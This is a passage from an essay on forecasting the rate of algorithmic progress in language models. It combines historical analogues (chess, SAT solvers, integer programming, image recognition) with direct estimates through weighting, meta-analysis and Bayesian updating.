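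1. Give each candidate model a starting probability.
2. Calculate how probable the observed data would be if that model were true.
3. Multiply the two and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

To use it here, a forecaster has to turn each analogue into a hypothesis, for example that language models improve at the same rate as chess programs did. This is a much stronger claim than saying chess is relevant.

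Suppose researchers find that the computation language models need for a fixed result has fallen by a factor of three in two years. The measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.3, and the forecaster began with equal probabilities. (The measurement and its error are invented.)

| Hypothesis | Predicted gain in two years | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming rate | 3.6x | 25% | 43% |
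| Image recognition rate | 2.8x | 25% | 54% |
| Chess rate | 1.6x | 25% | 3% |
| SAT rate | 1.1x | 25% | Less than 0.1% |

Integer programming gets almost as much weight as image recognition, although its methods have little in common with neural networks. Similarity can affect the forecast only through the starting probabilities, and in this example a single measurement removes nearly all of that effect. Starting with 60% on image recognition gives a final average halving time of about 15 months, and starting with 10% gives about 14.

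Similarity weighting needs only a description of each field, so forecasters can use it before anyone has measured the target. Bayesian model averaging needs at least one measurement of the target and a realistic estimate of its error. Researchers have now directly estimated algorithmic progress in language models, so both methods are available. But if laboratories' choices about computation bias those estimates, as Whitfill argues, a forecaster who accounts only for random error will shift the weights too far.

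Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the candidates is right. If the true halving time were 25 months, repeated measurements like the one above would eventually put almost all the weight on chess, whose halving time of 36 months is the closest of the four. The forecast would then settle at 36 months with very little uncertainty. A similarity-weighted average of several fields could land near 25.

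### Why equal weights often do well

People who combine economic and business forecasts have repeatedly found that a plain average is hard to beat. One reason is that even the best weights can improve on it only slightly. Suppose two unbiased estimates have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 2. The best weights are two-thirds on the more reliable estimate and one-third on the other, which gives a combined error variance of about 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a plain average.

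| Weights | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Best possible (2/3 and 1/3) | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.75 |
| Best weights applied the wrong way round | 1.00 |

Choosing the right weights reduces the variance by 11% compared with equal weights, while reversing them increases it by 33%. Unequal weights therefore reduce the variance on average only if the forecaster identifies the better estimate more than three times in four. Nobody has a track record that good with analogues for algorithmic progress.

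Unequal weights make more sense when there is a track record to base them on. *Uncertainty in prospect evaluation*, a paper about estimating the value of oil prospects, tests the idea on a weekly competition in which film professionals predict opening-day ticket sales in Paris. Averaging only the top few forecasters' predictions, possibly weighted by credibility, gave the best results. Those forecasters had made many predictions and seen the outcomes.

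A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* suggested departing from an unweighted average, even without a track record, when some models are much less applicable, more brittle or less plausible than others, or too strongly correlated with other models in the set. These are good reasons to reduce the weight of a field with an obvious defect, but they don't justify fine distinctions, such as weighting one field at 0.30 and another at 0.22.

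### The scale of averaging

With equal weights, the four halving times average 46 months. The forecaster could also convert them to rates, average those and convert back. This gives 23 months, which is the halving time at the average rate of progress rather than the average halving time.

| Quantity averaged | Halving time | Gain over five years | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving times | 46 months | 2.5x | How long will a given reduction take, on average? |
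| Logarithms of halving times | 31 months | 3.9x | What is a typical rate, if being twice as fast and twice as slow count as equal errors? |
| Halvings per year | 23 months | 6.2x | How many halvings should we expect in a given period? |
| Gain after five years | 17.6 months | 10.6x | How much further will a fixed amount of computation go, on average? |
| Computation still needed after five years | 33 months | 3.5x | What share of today's computation will the same result need, on average? |

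The fields with the largest values influence each average most. SAT contributes 120 of the 185 months summed for the arithmetic mean of the halving times. If each field's rate is equally likely to apply to AI, the average wait for a hundredfold gain is about 26 years, mainly because the SAT rate implies a wait of 66 years. The average gain of 10.6x instead depends mostly on the fields that improved most, integer programming and image recognition, whose gains of 24.5x and 13.5x make up 89% of the total.

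The halving time implied by the average gain also depends on the length of the forecast. It is 21 months for a one-year forecast and 16 months for a ten-year forecast. Over longer periods it approaches 13 months, because the fastest field's gain eventually dwarfs the others. Applying the average halving time of 17.6 months to a ten-year forecast therefore underestimates the average gain.

The final row of the table would interest a regulator who sets rules by training computation. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, it will need about 2.8 × 10^25 on average in five years. Dividing 10^26 by the average gain of 10.6 gives only 9.4 × 10^24. The first figure is higher because it comes from dividing 10^26 by each gain and then averaging the results.

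The geometric mean of 31 months, which comes from averaging logarithms, is the most convenient default for describing the rate. It gives the same rate whether the forecaster starts from halving times or halvings per year, and a twofold error counts equally in either direction. To find an expected gain or waiting time, the forecaster should instead calculate it for each field and then average the results.

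The axioms behind similarity weighting require an average of Y, but they don't specify whether Y is a halving time, its logarithm or a gain. Gilboa and colleagues note that the approach also extends to other statistics, such as the median. A similarity-weighted median is the value at which the cumulative weight of the cases, ordered by value, reaches half the total. When that value belongs to one of the fields, the same field is the median on every scale in the table. But with four equally weighted fields, any value from 16 to 36 months is a median.

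### Two defensible sets of weights

Two forecasters can reasonably give the same analogues different weights. One thinks technical resemblance matters most and gives image recognition 60% of the weight. The other cares more about the quality of the record and gives image recognition only 10%, because its record covers just seven years and its test was only partly independent. She divides the rest equally among the fields with a long record, an independent test or both.

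| | Equal weights | Technical resemblance | Quality of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Image recognition | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| SAT competitions | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Average of halving times | 46 months | 24 months | 52 months |
| Average of logarithms | 31 months | 19 months | 35 months |
| Average of rates | 23 months | 17 months | 25 months |
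| Average five-year gain | 10.6x | 13.5x | 10.1x |

On the logarithmic scale, the two forecasters' halving times are 19 and 35 months, which mean five-year gains of about 8.7x and 3.3x. That is a large disagreement, given that both accept the same four records. But even with equal weights, changing which quantity is averaged can change the halving time more, from 46 months to 17.6.

The forecasters disagree much less about the average gain, which they put at 13.5x and 10.1x. The second forecaster gives SAT six times as much weight as the first does, but SAT hardly affects the average gain. She also gives more weight to integer programming, which affects it most. The weights may not be worth arguing about if a decision depends on the average gain over five years, but they matter far more if it depends on the typical rate or the average waiting time.

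Gilboa and colleagues offer a way to combine the two views. Under their conditions, a group with the same evidence will produce the same estimate as one person whose similarity function is the average of the group's. Averaging the two sets of weights, then using the result to average the logarithms, gives 26 months.

### Leaving out one field at a time

A forecaster can also check how much the result depends on any single field by removing each in turn and recalculating with equal weights.

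| Field left out | Average of halving times | Average of logarithms | Average of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 months | 31 months | 23 months |
| Integer programming | 57 months | 41 months | 30 months |
| Image recognition | 56 months | 38 months | 27 months |
| Chess | 50 months | 29 months | 20 months |
| SAT competitions | 22 months | 20 months | 18 months |

The geometric mean ranges from 20 to 41 months. Chess has little effect on it, so the uncertainty about how much of chess's progress came from software matters little here. SAT has the largest effect, and replacing its 120 months with either end of the contest range, 51 or 170, would move the geometric mean to 25 or 34 months. SAT is therefore the best place to start for a forecaster who has time to improve only one record. For the average of rates, integer programming matters most, because leaving it out lengthens the result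 by 8 months.

The same calculation shows how well the fields predict one another. The three other fields give 29 months for chess, close to the actual 36. But they give 41 months for integer programming, about three times the actual figure, and 20 months for SAT, a sixth of the actual figure. If these fields predict one another this poorly, their average may predict language models just as poorly.

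### Analogues that share causes or data

Four records provide less evidence than they seem to if they tend to be wrong together. When n estimates have equal error variances and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four analogues whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones. Adding more analogues with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2. Four numbers are too few to estimate the correlation, so the forecaster has to look for reasons why the records might share errors.

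Weighting every published halving time equally would favour the fields that people have measured most often. For example, a list might have three records for integer programming (13, 16 and 40 months), two for image recognition (16 and 9), and one each for chess (36) and SAT (120). The geometric mean of all seven is 24 months. Taking the geometric mean within each field first, and then across the four fields, gives 32 months. The second method is better here, particularly because the 13-month and 16-month integer programming records both come from Bixby. A forecaster who pools the overall range from Grace's survey with the integer programming series also counts some of Bixby's evidence twice.

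Estimates from separate data can still share an error if researchers analysed the data in the same way. Tamay Besiroglu worked on both the 8.4-month estimate for language models and the 9-month estimate for image recognition. Both come from equations fitted to models that other people had chosen to train, so the selection bias that Whitfill describes could distort both in the same direction. Their close agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if one had come from controlled experiments.

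Averaging across fields reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. If the selection for fast progress that Grace warned about makes every field look 20% faster than it should, the average will also be 20% too fast, however many fields it includes.

An analogue is useful because it correlates with the target, which is different from resembling it. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* describes an experiment that tests whether people take correlation into account. Participants value a lottery after seeing past results from it and from another lottery, and they know whether the two payoffs are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. If the payoffs are independent, the other lottery's results are irrelevant to the valuation, however alike the two lotteries look. Similarly, two fields of computing can closely resemble each other even when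 the speed of progress in one doesn't help predict the speed in the other. Integer programming and SAT solvers both work by searching through possible solutions, yet their halving times in the example differ ninefold.

One remedy for overlapping analogues is to group the fields that share a cause, average within each group, and weight the groups equally. But the result depends on which shared cause the forecaster chooses. Putting the three kinds of hand-written search program in one group and image recognition in another gives a geometric mean of 25 months. Grouping integer programming with image recognition, on the grounds that commercial investment drove both, while keeping chess and SAT separate gives 40 months. Grouping by the source of the figures pairs the two from Hernandez and Brown and the two based on Grace's survey, which gives 31 months again. Forecasters who group fields should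 therefore publish results for more than one grouping.

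## Treating the spread as a wide prior and updating it

An average such as 31 months doesn't show how much the four fields differ. Integer programming improved about nine times as fast as the SAT solvers, so frontier AI could differ just as much from the average. Statisticians who combine medical studies use a standard model that converts the spread among past cases into a range for a new case. A forecaster can use that range as a prior, meaning the probabilities held before seeing direct evidence, and then narrow it with measurements from language models.

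### Fields as draws from one distribution

The hierarchical model makes three assumptions:

1. Each field has a true halving time. The logarithms of these halving times come from one bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
2. The measured halving time of a field differs from the true one by some error.
3. Frontier AI's halving time is one more draw from the same distribution.

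A τ of 0.7 would put about two-thirds of fields within a factor of two of the centre.

Medical researchers call this model random-effects meta-analysis and apply it to studies instead of fields. The alternative assumes that every study measures one common value and that results differ only because of error. For halving times, that would mean chess programs and integer programming solvers improve at the same underlying rate, which is hard to believe.

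Most medical reviews that use the random-effects model report only the estimated mean and its confidence interval. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) calls this practice "highly misleading" and illustrates the problem with two sets of results. The first comes from eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, and the results agree closely. The second comes from 80 invented studies with widely differing results. Both sets have the same mean, and they also have the same standard error because the larger number of studies in the second set offsets their disagreement. A doctor who saw only the mean and standard error couldn't tell that the treatment effect is consistent in one set and highly variable in the other.

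Higgins and colleagues think the prediction for a new study is often the most relevant result. They calculate it as

centre ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated mean, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies falls. The formula gives the predictive interval, the range expected to contain the value for a new case, and becomes the usual interval for the average if τ² is left out.

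The paper's main example combined 14 studies comparing how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the average deficit was 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The predictive interval for a new study was wider, at −0.01 to 0.74, so a deficit in the next group of patients was likely but less certain than the average deficit.

More data narrows the interval for the average far more than the predictive interval for a new field. Suppose researchers measured 100 fields of computing and found the same centre and spread as in the four-analogue example. The 95% interval for the average halving time would be 25 to 38 months, but the 80% predictive interval for one more field would still be 8 to 114 months, because fields would still differ from one another.

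### Exchangeability

The model requires the forecaster to judge that the fields are exchangeable. Higgins and colleagues define this to mean that the true values may differ, but nobody can say in advance which will be larger. Formally, shuffling the labels leaves the joint probability distribution unchanged.

A forecaster can use an imaginary bet to test whether they think frontier AI and the four analogues are exchangeable. The bet is that frontier AI has the shortest true halving time of the five. If the fields are exchangeable, the chance of this is one in five, so fair odds are four to one. A forecaster who would accept much worse odds doesn't think the fields are exchangeable, and the halving times in the predictive interval are then too long for that forecaster's beliefs.

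This is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's demand that all the cases come "from the same barrel". It is also less strict in one respect, because it concerns what the forecaster knows and not how the cases arose. The forecaster doesn't have to assume that chess and SAT are a random sample from a population of fields, which Higgins and colleagues consider a substantial advantage of the Bayesian version of the model.

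Exchangeability can also hold after an adjustment. If fields with faster growth in computing power tend to improve faster, a forecaster could model that relationship and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable. Higgins and colleagues call this partial exchangeability. Four analogues are too few to estimate the adjustment, so it would have to come from theory or the forecaster's judgement.

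The model doesn't remove biases that the records share. If researchers tend to write up fields that improved quickly, as Grace suspects, the whole distribution is too low. Higgins and colleagues distinguish real differences between studies from differences in their bias, but admit the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

### The four-analogue example

The calculation treats the halving times of 13, 16, 36 and 120 months as exact:

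1. Take natural logarithms, which are 2.56, 2.77, 3.58 and 4.79.
2. Find their mean, 3.43, which converts back to 31 months, and their standard deviation, 1.01.
3. Divide the standard deviation by √4 to get the standard error of the mean, 0.50.
4. Combine the two as √(1.01² + 0.50²), which gives 1.13.
5. Multiply by t. For four exact values, t is 1.64 for an 80% interval, and 1.64 × 1.13 is 1.85. This corresponds to a factor of 6.3 in either direction.

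Dividing and multiplying 31 months by 6.3 gives the 80% predictive interval, about 5 to 195 months. The 95% interval uses a t-value of 3.18.

| | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the fields | 13 to 70 months | 6 to 153 months |
| A new field | 5 to 195 months | About 1 month to 93 years |

Over five years, the 80% range for a new field runs from a gain of about 1.2-fold to one of more than 4,000-fold.

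Some other technical choices would make the range even wider. The t values above have three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of fields. Higgins and colleagues use two fewer than the number of studies, to allow for error in the individual results. Their rule would give an 80% interval of about 4 to 258 months and a 95% interval of a week to more than 300 years. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls their rule an ad hoc modification.

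Allowing for measurement error also narrows the spread, because errors make the fields look more different than they are. If each of the four records were typically off by a factor of 1.5, the estimated spread of the true rates would fall from 1.01 to 0.92. The 80% interval (still with three degrees of freedom) would then be roughly 5.5 to 173 months, so measurement error of that size matters little here.

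### What four cases can support

Exchangeability implies that a fifth field is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the five, whatever the shape of the distribution. It therefore has a 20% chance of being faster than 13 months, a 60% chance of falling between 13 and 120 months, and a 20% chance of being slower than 120 months. The bell-shaped model gives similar figures of 25%, 59% and 16%.

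Any estimate beyond the observed range depends on that assumed shape, and four numbers are too few to test the shape or to determine the spread well. A standard 95% interval for the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.57 to 3.8. A typical field lies within a factor of 1.8 of the centre at the lower value and within a factor of 43 at the higher.

The upper end of the range also depends heavily on one record, SAT. Without it, the 80% predictive interval is 6 to 63 months instead of 5 to 195. The SAT figure is only an illustrative rounding, so it would be unwise to base a decision on whether the upper end is 63 or 195 months.

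*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution about such intervals even when their coverage is roughly right on average. A method can be right 95% of the time across many analyses and still produce some intervals that are far too narrow and others that are far too wide. The four analogues support a central halving time of a few years, uncertain by a factor of about two, and a spread wide enough to include halving times well under a year. They don't support the ends of the 95% interval. A halving time of one month would mean a gain of about 10^18 over five years, and nothing in the four records suggests this is possible.

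### The direct estimates

The estimate from Ho and colleagues has a much narrower range. Their abstract rounds it to 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. They calculated this interval on the assumption that their preferred equation has the right form. They evaluated about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

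Later versions widened the range but moved the centre only a little. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 NeurIPS paper, the preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling across equations gives 7.5 months with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and found a gain of between 1.5x and 64x a year, equivalent to halving times of 21 and 2 months. A forecaster who uses the original interval of 5 to 14 months is therefore assuming more precision than the researchers now claim.

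A different design avoids the need for one test that lasts a decade. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It then separates algorithms from computation in two steps:

1. Within a family of models built with the same methods and data, measure how much capability rises with training computation. The paper uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and capability rises by an average of 0.168 units each time computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).
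2. Subtract the effect of computation from the capability of leading models. The remainder rises by 0.297 units a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

A sixfold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of 4.6 months, but the result depends heavily on which LLaMA family is used in the first step. The oldest family implies a gain of 5x a year, the second 4x and the third 20x. Extra computation raised capability less in the third family, so the method attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. The researchers are suspicious of that family's result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical error, the range across families is 1x to 50x a year.

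The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Grace's survey. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a gain of 16x a year, which means the computation needed to reach a given level halves every 2.9 months. An average across levels, weighted by the analyst's judgement, gives about 60x a year, or a halving every 2 months.

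These figures describe how quickly others can match an existing capability, and they include improvements made after the main training run. They are also noisy; Epoch AI points out that one capability level implies a gain of 30,000x a year. MIRI's overall judgement is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 8-month estimate, gave a best guess of 10x a year, counting all training computation, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He added that his answer might change from day to day. The same article lists Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 estimate of 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x.

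Some papers estimate slower progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of about 1.6x a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed, or a halving time of 18 months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes a gain of only 7.5x over its whole sample period to algorithmic improvements that all developers shared, while the computation used by frontier models grew nearly 5,000x.

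| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) |
| The same study, recalculated by Epoch AI | Main training run | 3x | About 8 months (95%: 2 to 21) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly the main training run | 6x | 4.6 months (range: 2 months to no progress) |
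| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2.9 to 2 months |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 3.6 months (80%: 2 to 12) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3x | 7.6 months |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 18 months |

Other work from 2026 mostly reuses existing figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, which matches Ho and colleagues' original interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, still uses 8.4 months for training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organisation's work, had no newer estimate of the overall rate as of September.

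### Updating the prior

A forecaster can combine the prior with the 8-month estimate by treating both as normal distributions on the logarithmic scale:

1. Convert the direct estimate. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so an interval of 5 to 14 months has a log standard deviation of ln(14/5) / 3.92, or 0.263.
2. Weight each source by one over its variance. The analogues get 1/1.13², or 0.79, and the direct estimate gets 1/0.263², or 14.5.
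3. Average the logarithms with these weights. The direct estimate has 95% of the total, and the result is 8.6 months.

The 80% interval is about 6 to 12 months. Taken at face value, the direct estimate far outweighs the analogues, which change the forecast by only about two and a half weeks.

The normal distribution is an approximation here, since the predictive distribution from four fields has fatter tails. Keeping the fatter tails would slightly reduce the analogues' influence.

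But the direct estimate's 95% interval of 5 to 14 months accounts for only some sources of error. Labs' choices about compute or the effects of scale could also bias the equation, which would make the true error larger. A forecaster can allow for this by raising the log standard deviation to 0.8, which widens the interval to about 1.7 to 38 months.

A log standard deviation of 0.8 is close to what other intervals imply. The 90% interval in the conference paper's abstract, 2 to 22 months, implies 0.73. MIRI's 80% interval of 2x to 200x implies 0.79, and Ho's 2x to 50x implies 0.67. With a value of 0.8, MIRI's halving time of 2 months is 1.7 standard deviations from the 8-month estimate, so it remains possible. Whitfill's extreme reading, a halving time of more than six years, is 2.8 standard deviations away in the other direction. Taking that reading seriously would require a larger value.

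With a log standard deviation of 0.8, the direct estimate gets a weight of 1.56, against 0.79 for the analogues. The combined estimate is 12.6 months, with an 80% interval of about 5 to 29 months. Over five years, the central estimate implies a 27-fold gain.

| Log standard deviation of the direct estimate | Weight on the analogues | Combined halving time | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (face value) | 5% | 8.6 months | 6.2 to 12 months |
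| 0.5 | 16% | 10 months | 5.6 to 18 months |
| 0.8 | 34% | 12.6 months | 5.4 to 29 months |
| 1.13 | 50% | 15.7 months | 5.7 to 44 months |
| 1.5 | 64% | 18.9 months | 6.0 to 60 months |

The lower end of the interval hardly moves, while the upper end rises from 12 months to 60. Distrusting the direct estimate mainly makes slow progress more plausible. It doesn't make very fast progress more plausible in this calculation, because all the analogues are slower than 8 months.

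Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same kind of correction for the editor's sales forecast, keeping 60% of its difference from the average for similar books. The forecast in the third row of the table keeps 66% of the difference between the direct estimate and the analogues.

The calculation also shows that a dispute over analogues matters more when the 8-month estimate is less certain. Suppose two forecasters choose their fields by different defensible rules and arrive at centres of 16 and 60 months, a roughly fourfold difference, with the same spread as in the example. If both accept the 8-month estimate at face value, their updated forecasts are 8.3 and 8.9 months, a difference of 7%. If both use a log standard deviation of 0.8 for that estimate, their forecasts are 10 and 16 months, a difference of 56% before rounding.

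The choice of direct estimate matters at least as much. Updating the original prior with MIRI's estimate of 2.9 months, again with a log standard deviation of 0.8, gives 6.4 months instead of 12.6. That figure is better suited to forecasting how soon smaller companies will match today's best models than to forecasting the largest training runs.

### Allowing for the chance that history doesn't apply

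Drug developers have a similar problem when they use old trials to support new ones. A new trial usually gives some patients a placebo, and earlier trials have recorded how patients on a placebo fare. Developers can use those records to give fewer new patients the placebo. But the new patients may differ from the earlier ones in ways nobody anticipated.

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, begin with the predictive distribution for a new trial, much like the one calculated above for a new field. To guard against a mismatch, they mix it with a second, much vaguer distribution:

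prior = (1 − w) × historical distribution + w × vague distribution

The weight w is the probability, judged in advance, that the history conflicts with the new trial. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* explains that a weight of 0 uses the history in full, while a weight of 1 analyses the new trial on its own. New data then change the weight. If the results resemble those of the earlier trials, the historical part of the prior gains influence; otherwise, the vague part does. Schmidli and colleagues work through an example with four historical studies, the same number as the analogues.

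A forecaster could give 80% of the weight to the four-analogue distribution and 20% to a vague one, also centred at 31 months but with a log standard deviation of 2, so that its 80% interval runs from about 2 months to 33 years. Updating on the 8-month estimate at face value lowers the vague distribution's weight slightly, to 18%, because a halving time of 8 months isn't surprising given the four analogues. An equally precise estimate of 2 months, MIRI's fastest figure, would raise that weight to 48%. The historical records would then lose much of their influence, as they should if frontier AI turns out to be unlike them.

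With the more cautious log standard deviation of 0.8, the 8-month estimate gives a combined halving time of about 12 months under this prior, compared with 12.6 without the vague part. Putting 50% of the initial weight on the vague part gives 11 months. Including the vague part changes the result little when the evidence and the history roughly agree.

Choosing w is the hard part. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* describes a trial design that puts 50% of the weight on the vague part, because patients in the earlier and later trials were likely to differ considerably. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* notes that the weight depends on investigators' confidence that the old data are relevant, which is hard to express as a number. Trial designers can simulate many trials and choose a weight that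 limits false positives, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains. A forecaster has only one frontier AI to predict and can't calibrate the weight this way.

There may also be no clear line between relevant and irrelevant history. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, part of the drug company Novartis's statistical guidance, describes conflict between history and new data as a continuum of "tension". Frontier AI may resemble the older fields in only some respects, so w is best read as a rough measure of doubt about the whole comparison.

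### Whether so wide a prior is useful

A range of 5 to 195 months can change what a forecaster concludes from uncertain direct evidence, even though it would be a poor basis for most decisions on its own. With a log standard deviation of 0.8, the 8-month estimate alone implies a 19% chance that the halving time is under 4 months and an 8% chance that it is over 24 months. Combining the estimate with the analogues changes those chances to 4% and 16%, respectively. Someone deciding how quickly to lower a regulatory threshold on training computation might well act differently on the two forecasts.

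Before any direct evidence, the four-analogue prior gives about a 16% chance of a halving time of 8 months or less (a gain of roughly 3x a year or more) and about a 5% chance of 2 months or less (roughly 60x or more). A claimed gain of 60x a year therefore needs stronger evidence than a claimed gain of 3x, but the historical records don't rule it out.

A forecaster would need more evidence to justify a narrower prior. The interval of 13 to 70 months is for the average across fields. Using it as the 80% range for a new field would exclude the best-known direct estimate, a halving time of 8 months, even though that estimate is well within the variation among fields.

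### Expected gains and the tails

The wide tails cause a more serious problem when a forecaster calculates an average gain. In the combined forecast of 12.6 months, the chance of a halving time under 2 months is only about one in 400. But a halving time of 2 months means a gain of about a billionfold over five years, so these unlikely cases alone add more than 2 million to the average, while the median gain is 27-fold. The average is infinite, because the gain rises faster than the probability falls as the halving time approaches zero.

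The bell-shaped curve on the logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so it gives some probability even to a billionfold gain, without any basis in the records. Such a gain would reduce a training run of 10^26 operations to 10^17, roughly the size of the small laboratory experiments that Gundlach and colleagues ran. If a forecaster thinks this is impossible within five years, the distribution should exclude it. The forecaster should then publish the reason for the chosen limit, since the limit will largely determine the average gain.

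For most purposes it is safer to report the median and an interval. The combined forecast gives a median five-year gain of 27-fold and an 80% interval of about 4-fold to 2,000-fold. A forecaster who needs an average can average the share of today's computation that the same result will require in five years. This share can't fall below zero, and it can't rise above 100% unless algorithms get worse. Its average in this forecast is about 8%. Changing the probability of extremely short halving times barely affects that average, because the share is close to zero in those cases.

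### Counting the same evidence twice

Evidence from language models should go in either the prior or the update, not both. A forecaster who pools the 8.4-month estimate with the historical fields and then updates on the same estimate has counted it twice. Novartis notes that building a prior from the old studies and then updating it with new data is mathematically equivalent to fitting one hierarchical model to all the data. Fitting everything at once makes duplication easier to spot, because each measurement should appear only once in the dataset.

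Overlap between direct estimates is harder to avoid. MIRI takes its training computation figures from Epoch AI, whose researchers also produced the 8-month estimate and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. An error in how Epoch AI estimates computation could therefore affect all three. Suppose a forecaster has three estimates of 8 months, each with a log standard deviation of 0.8. Updating on them as if they were independent would give a halving time of 9.7 months, with an 80% interval of 5.6 to 17. If all three share an error, they should count as only one estimate, and the result is again 12.6 months, with an interval of 5 to 29.

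Expert judgements need particular care because they may draw on evidence already in the prior. When Epoch AI published Ho's figure of 10x a year, his supporting evidence included data on computer vision and an estimate by Dario Amodei. Updating the historical prior with his judgement would count image recognition, one of the four analogues, a second time. A forecaster should therefore either adopt the judgement as it stands or go back to the separate measurements behind it.

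## Whether research investment puts frontier AI outside every historical class

Chess programmers and solver companies never had research budgets like those of frontier AI companies. If money and talent speed up the search for better algorithms, the older fields may be a poor guide to AI, no matter how carefully a forecaster converts, weights and pools their records. Grace warned in 2013 that fields differ in how much effort goes into them, and those differences have since grown much larger.

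### The case for a break with history

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, but research uses a large share of AI companies' computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

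The same paper cites estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories also grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 blog post, puts each laboratory's workforce in the single-digit thousands. Chess programming, by contrast, relied heavily on hobbyists.

AI systems also do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A faster solver doesn't write the next solver, so frontier AI differs from older fields in kind as well as in scale. This is the best reason to think that no older field belongs in the same class.

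### The size of the effort and its growth

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that relates the effort researchers put in to the improvements they find. A standard version, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

dA/dt = k I^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computation needed for a fixed result), I is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort raises the rate of improvement at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises.

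Three steps give the long-run rate of progress:

1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of efficiency, g_A, is k I^λ A^(−β).
2. For g_A to stay constant, I^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If effort grows at the rate g_I, this means λ g_I = β g_A.
3. Rearrange to get g_A = (λ/β) g_I. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

In this model, the amount of research effort doesn't affect the long-run rate of progress. A field with 10,000 researchers progresses as fast in the long run as a field with 100 if both have the same r and their effort grows at the same rate.

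A large increase in effort still has only a temporary effect. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a field has a halving time of 36 months. Its funders then multiply its effort by ten and hold it there.

| Years after the increase | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 20 months |
| 3.9 | 36 months |
| 5 | 45 months |
| 10 | 87 months |

The field returns to its old rate of improvement after about four years and then keeps slowing, because improvements get harder to find while the effort stays the same. But its efficiency rises 12.6-fold in the first five years, compared with 3.2-fold at the old rate. The size of AI laboratories can therefore matter a good deal to a five-year forecast if they only recently became large, but it can't justify extending a fast rate indefinitely.

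### Adjusting a halving time

The model gives a forecaster a way to adjust an analogue instead of rejecting it. Suppose the older field has a halving time of 36 months, as chess does in the four-analogue example, and its research effort grew 10% a year:

1. A 36-month halving time is a continuous growth rate of 0.231 a year, and 10% a year is a continuous rate of 0.095.
2. Divide one by the other. The field's r is 0.231 / 0.095, or 2.4.
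3. Assume that frontier AI has the same r and that its effort grows 2.3-fold a year, which is within the estimates for laboratory staff. The continuous rate is 0.833.
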